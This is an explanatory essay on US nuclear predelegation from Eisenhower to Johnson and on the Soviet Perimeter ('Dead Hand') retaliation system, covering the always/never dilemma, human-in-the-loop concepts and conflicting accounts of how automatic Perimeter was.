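# Nuclear Predelegation, the Soviet Perimeter System and Their Lessons for AI in Nuclear Command

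## Why a nuclear state gives launch authority away in advance

In nuclear predelegation, a national leader authorizes named subordinates in advance to use nuclear weapons without a further order if stated conditions hold. The United States adopted it in the 1950s under President Dwight Eisenhower so that its forces could still retaliate if a Soviet attack killed the president or cut him off from them. The Soviet Union feared the same kind of attack and built Perimeter, known in the West as Dead Hand, to send retaliatory launch orders after Soviet leaders were dead. Both governments kept their arrangements secret during the Cold War.

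### Always and never

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by ensuring that any aggressor would suffer unacceptable harm in return. Cortino and Murphy, in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, write that it depends on a credible guarantee that the forces can strike under any circumstances. Peter Feaver, a scholar of civil-military relations, explained what happens when that guarantee looks weak in *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, his 2017 testimony to a US Senate committee. If rivals believe that a clever first strike could make the arsenal unusable, they have a strong reason to strike early in a crisis. But a single accidental or unauthorized detonation could also set off a war that no government had chosen. The weapons must therefore always work when the leader orders their use and never work otherwise, which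 Feaver calls the always/never dilemma.

A safeguard against one failure tends to make the other more likely. For example, a permissive action link is a lock that keeps a warhead inert until someone enters a code. It stops a thief or a rogue officer, but it also stops a loyal officer whose superiors died before they could send the code. Giving the codes to more people solves that problem, but it also means more people can fire by mistake, in panic or on their own initiative. Engineers like systems that fail safe, meaning that nothing dangerous happens when a part breaks. Taken too far in a nuclear force, that preference can produce a system that would, in Feaver's term, "fail impotent". Peter Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists, uses "fail-deadly" for the opposite design, which guarantees retaliation even after an enemy has struck the leadership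 and the command posts.

Feaver does not think the dilemma has a solution, only a balance that governments have to keep adjusting as technology and their rivals change. In *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit* (2017), he and his co-author Kenneth Geers turn the dilemma into a trilemma by adding a third demand, that elected civilians control nuclear weapons far more closely than ordinary ones. An officer who fires at the right enemy after a real attack has satisfied "always" without breaking "never" in its plain sense, but may still have made a decision that belonged to elected civilians.

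### What decapitation would break

A state has a second-strike capability if it can absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate. Bombers in the air, hardened silos and submarines at sea all help the weapons survive, but surviving weapons are of little use if nobody can order their use. Decapitation is an attack that kills or cuts off the leaders authorized to give that order. It appeals to an attacker because a few people and their communications are a much smaller target than an entire arsenal. The danger is greatest where only one person holds the authority, as the president does in the United States.

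Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, connects that person to the weapons. It consists of the people, sensors, links and procedures that carry warning to the leaders and orders to the forces. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites estimates that the American version includes about 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. Satellites detect the heat of a missile launch, and radars then track the missiles in flight. Warning officers compare the two because sensors that rely on different physical principles are unlikely to produce the same error at the same time. Senior officers and advisers join the president in a conference, the president decides, and a command centre sends the decision to the crews as a coded message. The system must work during and after an attack on the United States, so the country maintains airborne command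 posts that can take over from centres on the ground.

It also has to work fast. The Congressional Research Service says in its briefing on launch authority that a missile would take about 30 minutes to reach the United States from Russian territory, and perhaps half that from a submarine near the coast. Detection, communication and launch take up part of that time, and some analysts estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to decide.

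A government that doubts its NC3 would survive an attack can try to strengthen it, plan to fire before the enemy's missiles arrive, or arrange for retaliation to go ahead without its leaders. The last option means either giving authority to subordinates or building a machine to act in the leaders' place. Feaver and Geers explain that delegation is tempting because hardening the network against every worst case would be prohibitively expensive, if it were possible at all, while a set of written instructions is "essentially free". The temptation extends beyond the superpowers. The Institute for Security and Technology (2020) observes that some states cannot accept a force that would be unable to fire if its command system failed, and may therefore loosen control as a crisis worsens. But the political scientist Giles David Arceneaux argues that giving lower commanders the ability to fire early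 in a crisis endangers stability between the rivals, and the Nautilus Institute's *NC3 and Crisis Instability* warns that the steps a vulnerable country takes to protect its arsenal could cause an accidental or unauthorized nuclear war.

### Delegating to people and delegating to machines

Predelegation is a permission, so the commander who holds it may, at least in principle, decide not to use it. It is given to particular people, usually the holders of certain posts. It applies under set conditions, such as when an attack is under way and no one can reach the president. The commander needs no further order, because the advance instruction replaces the one the president would have given.

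Whoever writes the instruction can make it as narrow or as broad as he likes. Permission to fire nuclear air-defence missiles at incoming bombers gives away much less authority than permission to attack cities on another continent. Feaver and Geers find the case stronger for defensive weapons, which are useful only for a very short time and are less likely to widen the war, though they would explode over friendly territory. However narrow the wording, the commander must physically hold everything needed to give a valid launch order, because the permission is meant for when all contact with the leadership has been lost. Feaver and Geers point out that such a commander can therefore make an unauthorized launch look authorized to everyone below him. A lock that needed a code from the capital would remove that danger, but it would also prevent the commander from launching when contact was lost.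 The state therefore has to trust the commander's integrity, backed by selection and training.

An automated retaliation system, once switched on, determines by preset or learned rules that an attack has occurred and launches without a further human decision. The rules might be a simple threshold, such as a set number of seismic shocks and minutes of radio silence, or a pattern that a program has learned from data. In a semi-automatic system, machines detect, transmit and relay, but at least one person must still act before launch. Feaver told the senators that building a launch sequence without any human element had been technically possible for decades, and that every generation of strategic leaders had thought it "foolhardy in the extreme".

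The two kinds of delegation are distinct in principle but can be hard to tell apart in practice. Feaver and Geers concede that predelegation seems to bring some automaticity, and they compare it with the interlocking mobilizations of 1914. A commander who is told he *may* respond after weighing the situation still has a decision to make. But if he is told he *will* respond with everything if the president cannot be found, he only has to check the conditions and pass on the order, which is roughly what a machine would do, although he could still refuse and a machine could not.

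### Four things that are not predelegation

The law already provides for a president's death. Under the Constitution and the Presidential Succession Act of 1947, authority passes to the vice president, then to the Speaker of the House, the Senate's president pro tempore and the members of the cabinet. Succession transfers the whole office, whereas predelegation lends one power, on conditions, and the president keeps the legal authority and can take the power back once communications return. Feaver and Geers doubt that succession could keep up with a nuclear attack, which might kill many of the successors within minutes and leave in charge an official who knows little about the war plans. They are more critical still of "devolution", under which command would pass from the president to the secretary of defense and then to the next most senior officer. If communications failed, recovered and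 failed again, several people might each believe they were in charge.

Predelegation works only if the commander has both the authority to order a launch and the launch codes. The two are easily confused, largely because of the briefcase that follows the American president. Mackenzie Knight-Boyle (2025) explains in *All the King's Weapons* that the card the president carries bears a code that proves who he is, while the codes that unlock the missiles reach the crews inside the launch order. Bill Clinton reportedly mislaid his card for months but remained the only person entitled to order a strike, and someone who stole the card would not have gained that right. The National Security Archive's *Bill Clinton-Boris Yeltsin Discussions of the Nuclear Football* (2018) quotes a former White House communications chief who compared the orders in the briefcase to half of a torn dollar bill, with the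 Pentagon holding the other half.

Launch on warning means firing after sensors report an attack but before the incoming missiles land. It is an alternative to predelegation as a response to the threat of decapitation, because leaders give the order while they are still alive and don't need to delegate authority. But they must decide quickly, which brings the risk of a false trigger, where the conditions for launch appear to be met although no nuclear attack has taken place. The Congressional Research Service notes that the United States received several false warnings during the Cold War. Defenders of the option reply that a president can always wait and would be unlikely to mistake an ambiguous signal for an all-out attack. James Winnefeld (2019), a retired US admiral, has argued for planning a delayed response instead. That would give leaders more time to decide, but it makes decapitation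 a greater concern, since someone with authority must still be alive and in contact after the warheads have landed.

A standing American war plan authorizes nobody to fire until the president gives an order, though it can look like a decision already taken. Planners maintain a set of strike options, with targets and weapons chosen long beforehand, in what officials call the black book. The president can pick one, ask for something else or do nothing.

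### Three questions and a loop

Labels such as "automatic" and "under human control" leave out a lot, so it helps to ask of any arrangement who or what judges that the conditions for launch are met, who or what fires, and whether anyone can still refuse or recall the weapons.

In the ordinary American procedure, the president decides whether to launch, with the help of sensors and advisers, and military crews carry out the order. PBS's *Ex-general says nuclear launch order can be refused* (2017) reports that Robert Kehler, a retired general and former head of US Strategic Command, told senators that officers can refuse an illegal order. The Congressional Research Service thinks legal doubts would more likely lead to consultation and a changed order than to outright refusal. Knight-Boyle reports that five crews share control of each squadron of 50 land-based missiles and that two of the five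 can launch them, so a single crew has little power to stop the others. Nobody can recall a missile once it has been launched.

In *What the Iran War Proved About America's Nuclear Weapons Threat*, Bruce Bennett (2026) describes a 2022 North Korean law under which the country's nuclear weapons launch automatically the moment its command and control is endangered. That could mean a computer wired to the missiles, but it could just as well mean officers with instructions to fire, which would be predelegation with very little discretion. The word "automatically" does not specify which, or who decides that the danger is real.

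Military writers describe a human as in, on or out of the loop. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* gives the Pentagon's 2012 definition, under which a human is *in the loop* if the weapon needs an operator to select and authorize its targets. A human *on the loop* can stop the machine, but it does not need his approval to act. With a human *out of the loop*, the system runs without human approval or intervention. A nuclear launch therefore needs authorization from a person in the loop, whereas a person on the loop can only stop it.

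These terms don't specify which human must be in the loop or what that person must know. A general with predelegated authority is in the loop just as a president is, so predelegation passes a test that most people would assume requires an elected leader. Both gaps matter for the pledges of human control that nuclear governments have made.

### A submarine out of contact

Under predelegation, a leader authorizes subordinates in advance to launch nuclear weapons if certain conditions are met. For example, a president might leave a letter in a missile submarine's safe, permitting the captain to fire if the submarine loses all contact for 48 hours and the captain is satisfied that a nuclear attack has struck the country. If the submarine then hears nothing from the capital for two days, and its sonar records what might be distant explosions, the captain opens the letter and judges whether its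 conditions are met. The crew carries out the launch, and any officer whose cooperation it requires can refuse. The permission lapses if a message from the president arrives before launch.

Without the letter, a crew with the technical means to fire would still lack the authority, and a launch would be unauthorized even if the captain sincerely believed that his country was gone. American crews were once in a similar position. According to Knight-Boyle, the Pentagon did not finish removing their technical ability to launch when out of contact until 1997, when the last submarine missiles received coded locks.

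If instead the vice president has taken office and sends a valid order through a relay aircraft, the captain is carrying out an order from the new president. He has to check that the message is genuine, but he no longer decides whether an attack took place.

A computer could replace the letter. It would count the hours of silence, match the sounds against stored recordings of nuclear explosions and launch the missiles. This would be automated retaliation, with no human in the loop. If the captain had a switch to stop the countdown, he would be on the loop. If the computer only unlocked the firing key and the captain had to turn it, the system would be semi-automatic and he would be in the loop. But the computer would already have assessed whether an attack had occurred, and a captain under the sea with no other source of news might find little reason to disagree.

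The captain with the letter and the computer differ most clearly in a false alarm, when the antenna has failed and the apparent explosions were an undersea earthquake. The captain can surface, search for civilian radio stations or wait another day. The computer can do those things only if its designers thought of them. This is a strong argument for the captain, but he may be exhausted or already convinced that an attack has happened. After a real attack, he may also keep looking for certainty that never comes, in which case the strike on the leadership will have prevented retaliation.

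## American predelegation from Eisenhower to Johnson

American predelegation began with air defence. In the mid-1950s the main Soviet threat to the United States came from bombers, and existing anti-aircraft weapons could not reliably hit aircraft flying that high and fast. A nuclear warhead could miss by a wide margin and still destroy its target. In February 1955 a panel under James Killian, president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, recommended making such warheads the main armament of air defence. It also wanted the military to have "advance authority" to fire them, because the bombers might arrive before officers could reach the president. The panel thought the danger to people on the ground was slight. According to the National Security Archive's *Deployments Had Dangerous Potential Because of Predelegation Arrangements* (2010), it calculated that all the air-defence warheads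 together would have about the explosive power of one strategic bomb.

Eisenhower saw the problem the same way. Knight-Boyle quotes him asking the National Security Council in February 1956 whether a commander whose radar showed a group of enemy bombers about to attack wouldn't use every weapon he had. The next month Eisenhower added a sentence to the country's basic security policy requiring any authorization "given in advance" to come from the president. The President and the Bomb, a documentary website, treats the sentence as a hint of the predelegation to come. In April Eisenhower signed the first such authorization, which let air-defence forces use nuclear weapons against attacking aircraft under set conditions.

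### The 1957 authorization and its instructions

On 22 May 1957 Eisenhower approved a much wider authorization. It kept the air-defence authority and added authority to defend against attack from the sea, to defend American forces abroad or in international waters against Soviet-bloc or Chinese attack, and to retaliate for a nuclear attack on the continental United States. It took effect only after the Pentagon wrote instructions, the State Department agreed to them and the president approved the text. That took until 1959, and revisions continued until May 1960.

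The main account of those instructions is *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*, by William Burr (2001) of the National Security Archive, a research institute that obtains and publishes declassified records. It lists among the authorized officers the heads of Strategic Air Command, which ran the long-range bombers, and of US forces in Europe and the Atlantic. The secretary of defense could also order retaliation after a nuclear attack on the United States if he could not reach the president or a successor (National Security Archive, 2001). Commanders could act alone only when "the urgency of time and circumstances clearly does not permit" a presidential decision, a phrase Feaver and Geers later used in their title.

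The attack also had to be major. *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons (Draft)* (Wellerstein, 2020) describes a version from February 1957 that ruled out a nuclear defence against minor attacks and told commanders to limit the number and size of weapons to what they needed. Under the later instructions, the attack had to be on the United States itself, or on major American forces with the evident aim of putting them out of action.

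Some of the drafting was loose. James Lay, executive secretary of the National Security Council, reviewed the August 1958 draft for the White House in *Memorandum From Lay to Gray*. Under the draft, a single submarine trying to enter a major American port submerged counted as an attack. Commanders could also assume that an unidentified aircraft or submarine taking part in an attack was Soviet or Chinese, and Lay asked what would happen if it belonged to a Middle Eastern country. Another clause allowed commanders to strike attacking forces inside Soviet or Chinese territory. Lay accepted that this was defence by the draft's definition, but he thought it might amount to retaliation if they used long-range weapons.

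The authority was temporary. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* explained that the authority existed because an attack might disrupt communications, and that it lapsed as soon as the commander could reach the president or whoever was entitled to act for him. Each commander had to make sure that nobody assumed this authority "through accident or misinformation".

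Eisenhower insisted that a commander who had lost contact with Washington must know "in fact" that a nuclear attack had struck the continental United States. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* told the admiral to identify every possible means of communication beforehand and to try them all when the time came. Only if he established that communication was impossible could he "assume that an attack has occurred on the United States". As written, the rule let him treat a long enough silence as evidence of an attack. The text around this passage is still secret, and Burr suspects that later versions replaced the ones now public, so the final rule may have demanded more.

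Eisenhower worked on the wording himself. At a meeting on 27 June 1958 he objected that delegating to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out", though he conceded that a fast response might require more delegation. In November 1959 he wrote to Thomas Gates, the deputy secretary of defense, about the danger of "giving license" to use the weapons. He asked Gates to meet the commanders so that they would all understand the instructions the same way.

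Secretary of State John Foster Dulles worried more about the allies. He expected the instructions to leak to allied governments, which might then try to restrict American use of nuclear weapons or even expel American forces. Eisenhower responded by limiting the instructions to six or seven commanders, each of whom would certify that he had shown them to nobody else. The president also agreed that commanders defending forces abroad must not violate agreements with the host country. But Lay noticed that the new draft gave some hosts less protection than the old one, because a clause that had required the consent of the country concerned now required only compliance with any existing agreement.

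Daniel Ellsberg, who studied nuclear command in the Pacific for the RAND Corporation around 1960, gave a more alarming account in his memoir *The Doomsday Machine* (2017). He wrote that the Pacific commander had passed his authority to subordinates, and that some of them had passed it on again. The declassified rules make the first step plausible. Lay recorded that the 1957 authorization could extend to the commanders of numbered armies, fleets and air forces, but no lower. The National Security Archive reports that by December 1958 Eisenhower did not want even the general in charge of the Seventh Army in Europe to receive the authority without specific presidential approval. Any officer who passed it further down was breaking the rules, though some may have done so. The individual instructions that the Archive published in 1998 were for Strategic Air Command, Europe and the Atlantic, so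 they do not settle what happened in the Pacific.

### Kennedy and Johnson keep the orders

On 19 January 1961, the day before John F. Kennedy's inauguration, General Andrew Goodpaster showed him the book of advance authorizations during a briefing on the emergency satchel, now called the nuclear football (Burr, 2025). Eleven days later McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, warned him that a subordinate who faced a substantial Russian attack and could not reach the president might "start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative". Kennedy left the instructions in place because, according to Burr (2020), he did not want to go against a major military decision by Eisenhower, who had commanded the D-Day landings.

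The orders therefore remained in force through the Berlin crisis and the Cuban missile crisis. In October 1962 General John Gerhart, who commanded North American air defence, sent anti-aircraft missiles to Florida, where the rules of engagement allowed only conventional warheads. He reminded the Joint Chiefs that he already had authority to use nuclear ones and asked whether it still covered a raid from Cuba. The Chiefs restricted him to conventional weapons unless a pattern of actions elsewhere indicated a wider attack. Gerhart also told them that most of his Nike-Hercules missile units around the country had no conventional warheads. A general in the Pentagon war room had to ask his staff whether this was true, and it mostly was. The unit sent to Florida had conventional warheads, but crews at most other sites would have had very little to fire if ordered not to use nuclear ones.

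Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara turned against predelegation soon afterwards. The National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) reports that he told colleagues in January 1963 that a commander might mistake an accidental launch or explosion for an all-out attack, and that only the president should decide how to respond. Yet in March 1964 he recommended that Lyndon Johnson approve an updated version of the instructions, by then code-named Furtherance. Johnson approved it on 26 March, on the understanding that the instructions were "basically the same" as Eisenhower's.

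Notes from Johnson's briefing on 4 March show how casually officials treated the succession. If commanders could not reach the president or vice president, the power would be "in McNamara's hands". The vice presidency had been vacant since Johnson succeeded Kennedy, so the Speaker of the House was next in line by law.

Bundy summarized the orders for Johnson that September in the White House's *Summary of the existing plans for emergency use of nuclear weapons* (1964), which described four emergencies. Commanders could fire at military targets in the air or at sea without contacting the president if the United States faced an air or space attack, or an imminent missile attack from the sea, and the delay would make it impossible to stop the attack. After a nuclear attack on the country, they had to make every effort to reach him before striking the Soviet Union. After a major assault on American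 forces abroad, they had to make every effort "consistent with the preservation" of their command to reach him, and could then use nuclear weapons against the hostile forces but not against the Soviet Union. Bundy attributed the greater freedom in the first two cases to Eisenhower's belief that using nuclear weapons was much less serious when they would hit only military forces.

The political scientist Peter Roman, who called the arrangement "Ike's Hair Trigger", asked why civilian leaders willingly gave up control in such a critical area and accepted the added danger. Part of the answer is that in the 1950s the United States had almost no early warning and no efficient way to carry a nuclear order from the president to the forces. Eisenhower also trusted his commanders and, in Burr's reading, could tolerate the risk because he did not believe that Soviet leaders would choose their own destruction.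 These reasons explain the decision of 1957 better than that of 1964, by which time the defense secretary had said that predelegation was against the national interest. Secrecy probably helped the orders to last. Burr (2012), in *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed*, notes that discussion of predelegation was constrained even in top-secret studies of the command system's weaknesses, so the experts best placed to criticize the arrangement could not do so freely.

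### A skirmish, an invasion and an accident

Suppose an American patrol and East German border guards exchange fire in 1960 and several soldiers die. The commander in Europe has no authority to use nuclear weapons, even if he cannot reach the president. The conditions for acting alone do not cover such a small clash, since the patrol is not a major force and nobody is trying to destroy the American army in Germany.

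For attacks on forces overseas, the instructions did not generally distinguish nuclear from conventional assault. Burr concludes that if Warsaw Pact armies had invaded West Germany with tanks and artillery and overwhelmed the American forces there, the commander in Europe could have answered with nuclear weapons. He would first have had to try to reach the president, though not for so long that he lost his command. He might not have needed West Germany's permission, since a 1961 US government paper listed it among the places where the United States faced "no limitations" on nuclear use. According to Bundy's summary, he could not have struck the Soviet Union itself. That limit was meant to stop a battle in Europe from becoming a general nuclear war, but it depended on Soviet restraint, and Soviet leaders publicly rejected the idea of a limited nuclear war.

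In the last case, a Soviet missile launched by accident destroys Washington in 1967 and kills the president. If the vice president is alive and in contact, he takes office and the commanders have no authority to act alone. If the commanders can reach nobody entitled to decide, the head of Strategic Air Command has to establish that a nuclear attack has taken place, and a Soviet warhead exploding on American soil would count as one. The orders then called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China, with no exception for an accident or for a country uninvolved in the attack.

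### The meeting of 14 October 1968

Johnson's advisers discussed this danger during talks about the Vietnam War. The National Security Archive's *Notes of the Meeting* (1968), taken by the White House aide Tom Johnson, record Clark Clifford, McNamara's successor, explaining that the existing orders called for a full response against both communist powers if the United States was attacked. He proposed allowing a limited response, directed at only one of the two countries, since the attack might be small or accidental. Under his proposal, a conventional attack would bring a conventional response instead of the nuclear one then planned, and commanders would receive a second document, a guide to American nuclear agreements with other governments.

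Walt Rostow, the national security adviser, said of the old arrangement, "This was dangerous." The Joint Chiefs agreed, and Johnson approved the change the next day. After the change, the commander in the West German case would have had to keep fighting with conventional weapons, and the commander in the accident case could have chosen a limited strike on the Soviet Union alone. The 1956 air-defence authority stayed in force.

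It is unclear why the old orders included China. The Joint Chiefs had earlier written of retaliating against "the enemy identified as responsible", and Bundy's summary for Johnson named only the Soviet Union. The war plan that the commanders would have carried out is probably the explanation. The first integrated plan, drawn up in 1960, called for striking the whole communist bloc at once, and the head of the Marine Corps, General David Shoup, objected that this was unfair to China if it had done nothing. By a 1961 estimate, the full force would have killed about 108 million people in the Soviet Union and 104 million in China. Later plans let the president spare a country, but Burr thinks the 1964 instructions did not tell a commander acting without a president to do the same. He cannot explain why the correction took until 1968, especially as McNamara had wanted more flexible war plans for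 years.

Burr calls the old response "automatic", a word that does not appear in the notes of the meeting. It describes an order that gave the commander no choice about how much to fire or at whom. But no computer or sensor could have launched anything under Furtherance. A general had to satisfy himself that an attack had occurred and that he could reach nobody above him, and crews had to obey him. He could also recall bombers on the way to their targets, and the chiefs told the Atlantic commander to warn his crews that this could happen.

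### How the secret came out

The air-defence authority was barely a secret. General Earle Partridge, who ran continental air defence, told *U.S. News & World Report* in September 1957 that the president had already approved firing at hostile aircraft. He expected to be on the phone to Washington "when the thing went off". The *New York Times* repeated the story a year later, and the Pentagon then tightened its ban on public comment. The wider instructions stayed secret longer. When Barry Goldwater, the Republican presidential candidate, talked about predelegation in 1964, Johnson denied that any such authority existed. Bundy advised him to make a statement in case Eisenhower accused him of deception, but Johnson did not correct the record.

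In 1983 the historian David Rosenberg published perhaps the first reference to the broader instructions. Researchers began asking for the text in 1989, and the National Security Archive joined them in 1993. Two sets of releases in 1998 included the 1957 authorization and Bundy's summary, and confirmed that Eisenhower had delegated the authority and that Johnson had renewed it. Most of the 1959–60 instructions followed in 2001. The notes of the 1968 meeting came out in full only in 2012, nine years after the Archive requested them. Much of this declassification depended on an appeals panel that could overrule the departments, and did so 81 times in one batch of 96 documents.

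Parts of the Eisenhower instructions are still secret, apparently because the Pentagon argued in 2001 that they related to war plans then in effect. The 1964 text that Burr published is almost entirely blacked out, and the revised orders of 1968 remain largely classified, so nobody outside government can say what Johnson's advisers meant by a "limited response". The public record also doesn't show whether Richard Nixon changed the orders he inherited.

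Bruce Blair, a former missile officer who became an analyst at the Brookings Institution, found that predelegation continued at least through the late 1980s. Burr wrote in 2012 that the public record did not show whether it had survived, and that plans to keep the line of succession alive might have replaced it. Knight-Boyle concludes that the government has eliminated it entirely. She writes that the last formal authority appears to have ended in 1992. It allowed the head of North American air defence to use low-yield nuclear weapons over the United States and Canada, under severe restrictions and after repeated attempts to reach civilian leaders. If that date is right, the permission lasted longer than the nuclear air-defence weapons themselves, which the United States had retired by 1986. Robert Kehler, the former head of Strategic Command, told her that officials had gradually recognized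 that "the risks outweighed the benefits". He was in a position to know, and predelegation probably has ended, but the government has not released an order ending it.

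## The Soviet Perimeter system and how automatic it was

Soviet leaders would have had less warning of a nuclear attack than American ones. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025), by the analyst Pavel Podvig, explains that the country had no radars far enough forward to detect incoming missiles early, and that satellites added little time for a decision. In the second half of the 1960s, a government commission recommended that the Soviet Union ride out an attack and retaliate afterwards. One Soviet document assumed that only about 15 percent of the mobile launchers would survive, but that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. For the plan to work, an order to fire had to reach the surviving launchers. Engineers began work on Perimeter in 1974, and it went on duty in 1985, according to Beudot's *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead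 Hand*, a student paper that draws on the journalist David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand* (2009).

### From the war room to the missiles

In peacetime the Soviet forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order. If early-warning sensors reported an attack, the duty officer at the General Staff, the headquarters of the armed forces, would call the country's leaders on a secure network. Podvig thinks the call had to include the general secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. If they took the alarm seriously, they could send a preliminary command, which only opened the channels for a launch order. The General Staff would then wait for proof of the attack, usually nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If the leaders were still alive, they could order retaliation or decide against it.

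Perimeter was for the case in which the Soviet leaders were dead. The preliminary command authorized a reserve command post to order a launch under set conditions. Bruce Blair, who also studied American predelegation, seems to describe the same step in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (1993), a *New York Times* article based on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated the system. In his version, the General Staff sends a "fail deadly" message containing part of the codes that unlock the missiles. He expected the message to go from a war room under Moscow to a radio bunker 40 miles to the south.

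Once the system was on, sensors monitored for signs of a nuclear explosion. Witnesses differ slightly on what the sensors measured, but their lists include light, seismic shock, radiation and overpressure, the sudden rise in air pressure from a blast. Other equipment checked whether the bunker could still communicate with the General Staff. The system required both signs of an explosion and a loss of communication, so an earthquake or a broken cable alone would not be enough.

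If both conditions were met, the system would transfer launch authority to whoever was on duty in the bunker, according to Thompson's (2009) *Wired* article, *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine*. The article relied heavily on Valery Yarynich, a former colonel who had helped build Perimeter. Hoffman describes three duty officers in a globe-shaped concrete room deep underground.

A launch order then went out through a buried low-frequency antenna to command rockets up to 600 miles away. The rockets recorded the order, launched themselves and flew over the missile fields for about 30 minutes, sending firing signals by radio to the missiles below. Missiles in silos and on trucks would launch without any action by their crews.

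### The test of 13 November 1984

American intelligence tracked two Soviet long-range missiles fired 40 minutes apart that day, and the test seemed unremarkable. Blair later reconstructed the test. The General Staff sent its message from a simulated war room in Leningrad to a special radio station in the Moscow military district. The station sent a launch order to a command rocket, a converted SS-20 missile, at the Kapustin Yar test site. The rocket flew within radio range of SS-18 missiles in Kazakhstan and relayed the order to one of them, which left its silo and flew to a test area on the Kamchatka peninsula.

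The test showed that an order could travel from a bunker to an intercontinental missile without going through the missile's crew. It is weaker evidence about whether a fully automatic trigger or an officer at a switch would have sent the order, because a system with either could have passed. There had been no nuclear explosion to detect, and the General Staff was alive, so the testers must have either simulated the conditions for sending the order or told the station to transmit, and Blair doesn't specify which.

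Other specialists were cautious about Blair's claim when it appeared. The Independent reported their consensus that it was unlikely but by no means impossible.

### Conflicting witnesses

The best testimony about the trigger comes from interviews that the Pentagon contractor BDM conducted with former Soviet officials, collected in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995). General Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Strategic Rocket Forces, said in a December 1992 interview that a system then in place would automatically launch every remaining missile even if all the leaders and command centres were gone. He said that light, radioactivity and overpressure would trigger the command rockets, with "no need for anyone to push a button".

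Nine months later Viktor Surikov, a missile specialist, told Hines that he and his subordinates had designed such a trigger. His institute's director and the Central Committee secretary for military industry approved it. But Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the chief of the General Staff, turned it down, and the trigger "was never realized". Surikov said Akhromeev had acted on the advice of a trusted general, Korobushin.

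According to the automatic system's designer, the man who told the Americans about it had persuaded his superiors not to build it. Other interviewees also disagreed about whether it was built. General Andrian Danilevich, who advised the chief of the General Staff on doctrine, said the Soviets had explored automatic systems, found them "too dangerous and unreliable" and stopped developing them. But Burr and Savranskaya (2009) note in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* that several interviewees said the automatic trigger had been deployed, for use only in a crisis.

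The interviews with Korobushin and Surikov survive as summaries based on notes, so a misunderstood tense could greatly change the meaning. Korobushin also spoke in the office of Vitalii Kataev, a Central Committee official who joined in the conversation, so he and Kataev were not fully independent witnesses. The name "Dead Hand" may also have caused confusion, because it could mean the command rockets, which certainly existed, the sensor trigger, or the whole arrangement for retaliating without leaders. Korobushin may have conflated these, or he may have wanted the Americans to believe in the most frightening version.

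Documents give Surikov and Danilevich some support. According to Podvig, Soviet papers from the 1980s discuss an automatic mode that leaders could activate in a "threatening period", but the idea lacked support among the leadership and the system never operated that way. Someone in the chain of command would still have had to assess the situation. Hoffman similarly concluded that the Soviets drew up a fully automatic design, had second thoughts and built a semi-automatic system instead. That is probably right, although the operating instructions that would prove it are not public.

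### Deciders or operators

Blair and Hoffman both describe people in the bunker but disagree about their role. In Blair's account, a small team carries out "certain mechanical procedures" in an otherwise "totally automated" apparatus, while in Hoffman's, officers decide whether to launch the missiles. Both versions are semi-automatic if a launch requires someone to act, but an officer who turns a key because a light has come on adds little human judgment.

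Yarynich considered the crew a real safeguard and called it a "last layer of sanity" (Hoffman's book, quoted by Beudot). He thought the officers might refuse to launch because retaliation would be pointless once half the globe was gone. Hoffman was less hopeful and wrote that a well-drilled crew "would naturally push the button". When Thompson asked Yarynich what he would do alone in the bunker, with the sensors triggered and a checklist in front of him, he answered, "I cannot say if I would push the button."

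Soviet officers did not always do what the checklist required. Beudot, again following Hoffman, reports that in exercises many of them tried to call headquarters back to confirm a launch order. When Soviet forces once went on high alert by accident, all but one officer either did nothing or telephoned to ask whether the orders were genuine. This suggests that drilled men can hesitate. But a Perimeter bunker crew with doubts would have had nobody to call, because loss of contact was one of the conditions for passing the decision to them. They would have had to rely largely on the same sensor readings that the system had already registered as an attack.

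Podvig says it is unknown how much autonomy the operators had. They could probably refuse, but they had little independent information on which to base a refusal.

"Automated predelegation" is a fairly good name for Perimeter, because Soviet leaders gave permission in advance, as American presidents had, but equipment checked whether the conditions held and then passed the authority to the crew. An American commander under the Furtherance instructions had to check the conditions himself. He was also a senior officer supported by a headquarters, while the Soviet system gave the decision to whoever was on shift. The Soviet arrangement was tighter in one respect, because leaders had to switch it on during a crisis, whereas the American permission was always in force. The name would mislead only if readers took "automated" to mean that the machine also made the final decision to fire.

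Blair drew the same comparison in 1993, describing predelegation as an American doomsday machine that worked under much the same conditions but relied less on equipment and more on spreading the authority to launch. He wanted Washington to set an example by revoking any remaining predelegation, cutting the number of targets in its war plan, strengthening safeguards and preparing to take all nuclear forces off alert and store their warheads separately. He expected resistance in both countries because the changes would disturb relations between civilian leaders and the military.

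### Restraint and secrecy

Yarynich and Zheleznyakov, another of Thompson's Russian sources, said Perimeter was meant to calm leaders in a crisis. Zheleznyakov told Thompson that the point was "to cool down all these hotheads". A leader who sees signs of an attack and expects to die in it may feel he has to fire at once or lose the chance. With Perimeter, he could switch the system on and wait, which would avoid starting a war over a false alarm and still allow retaliation after his death if the attack was real.

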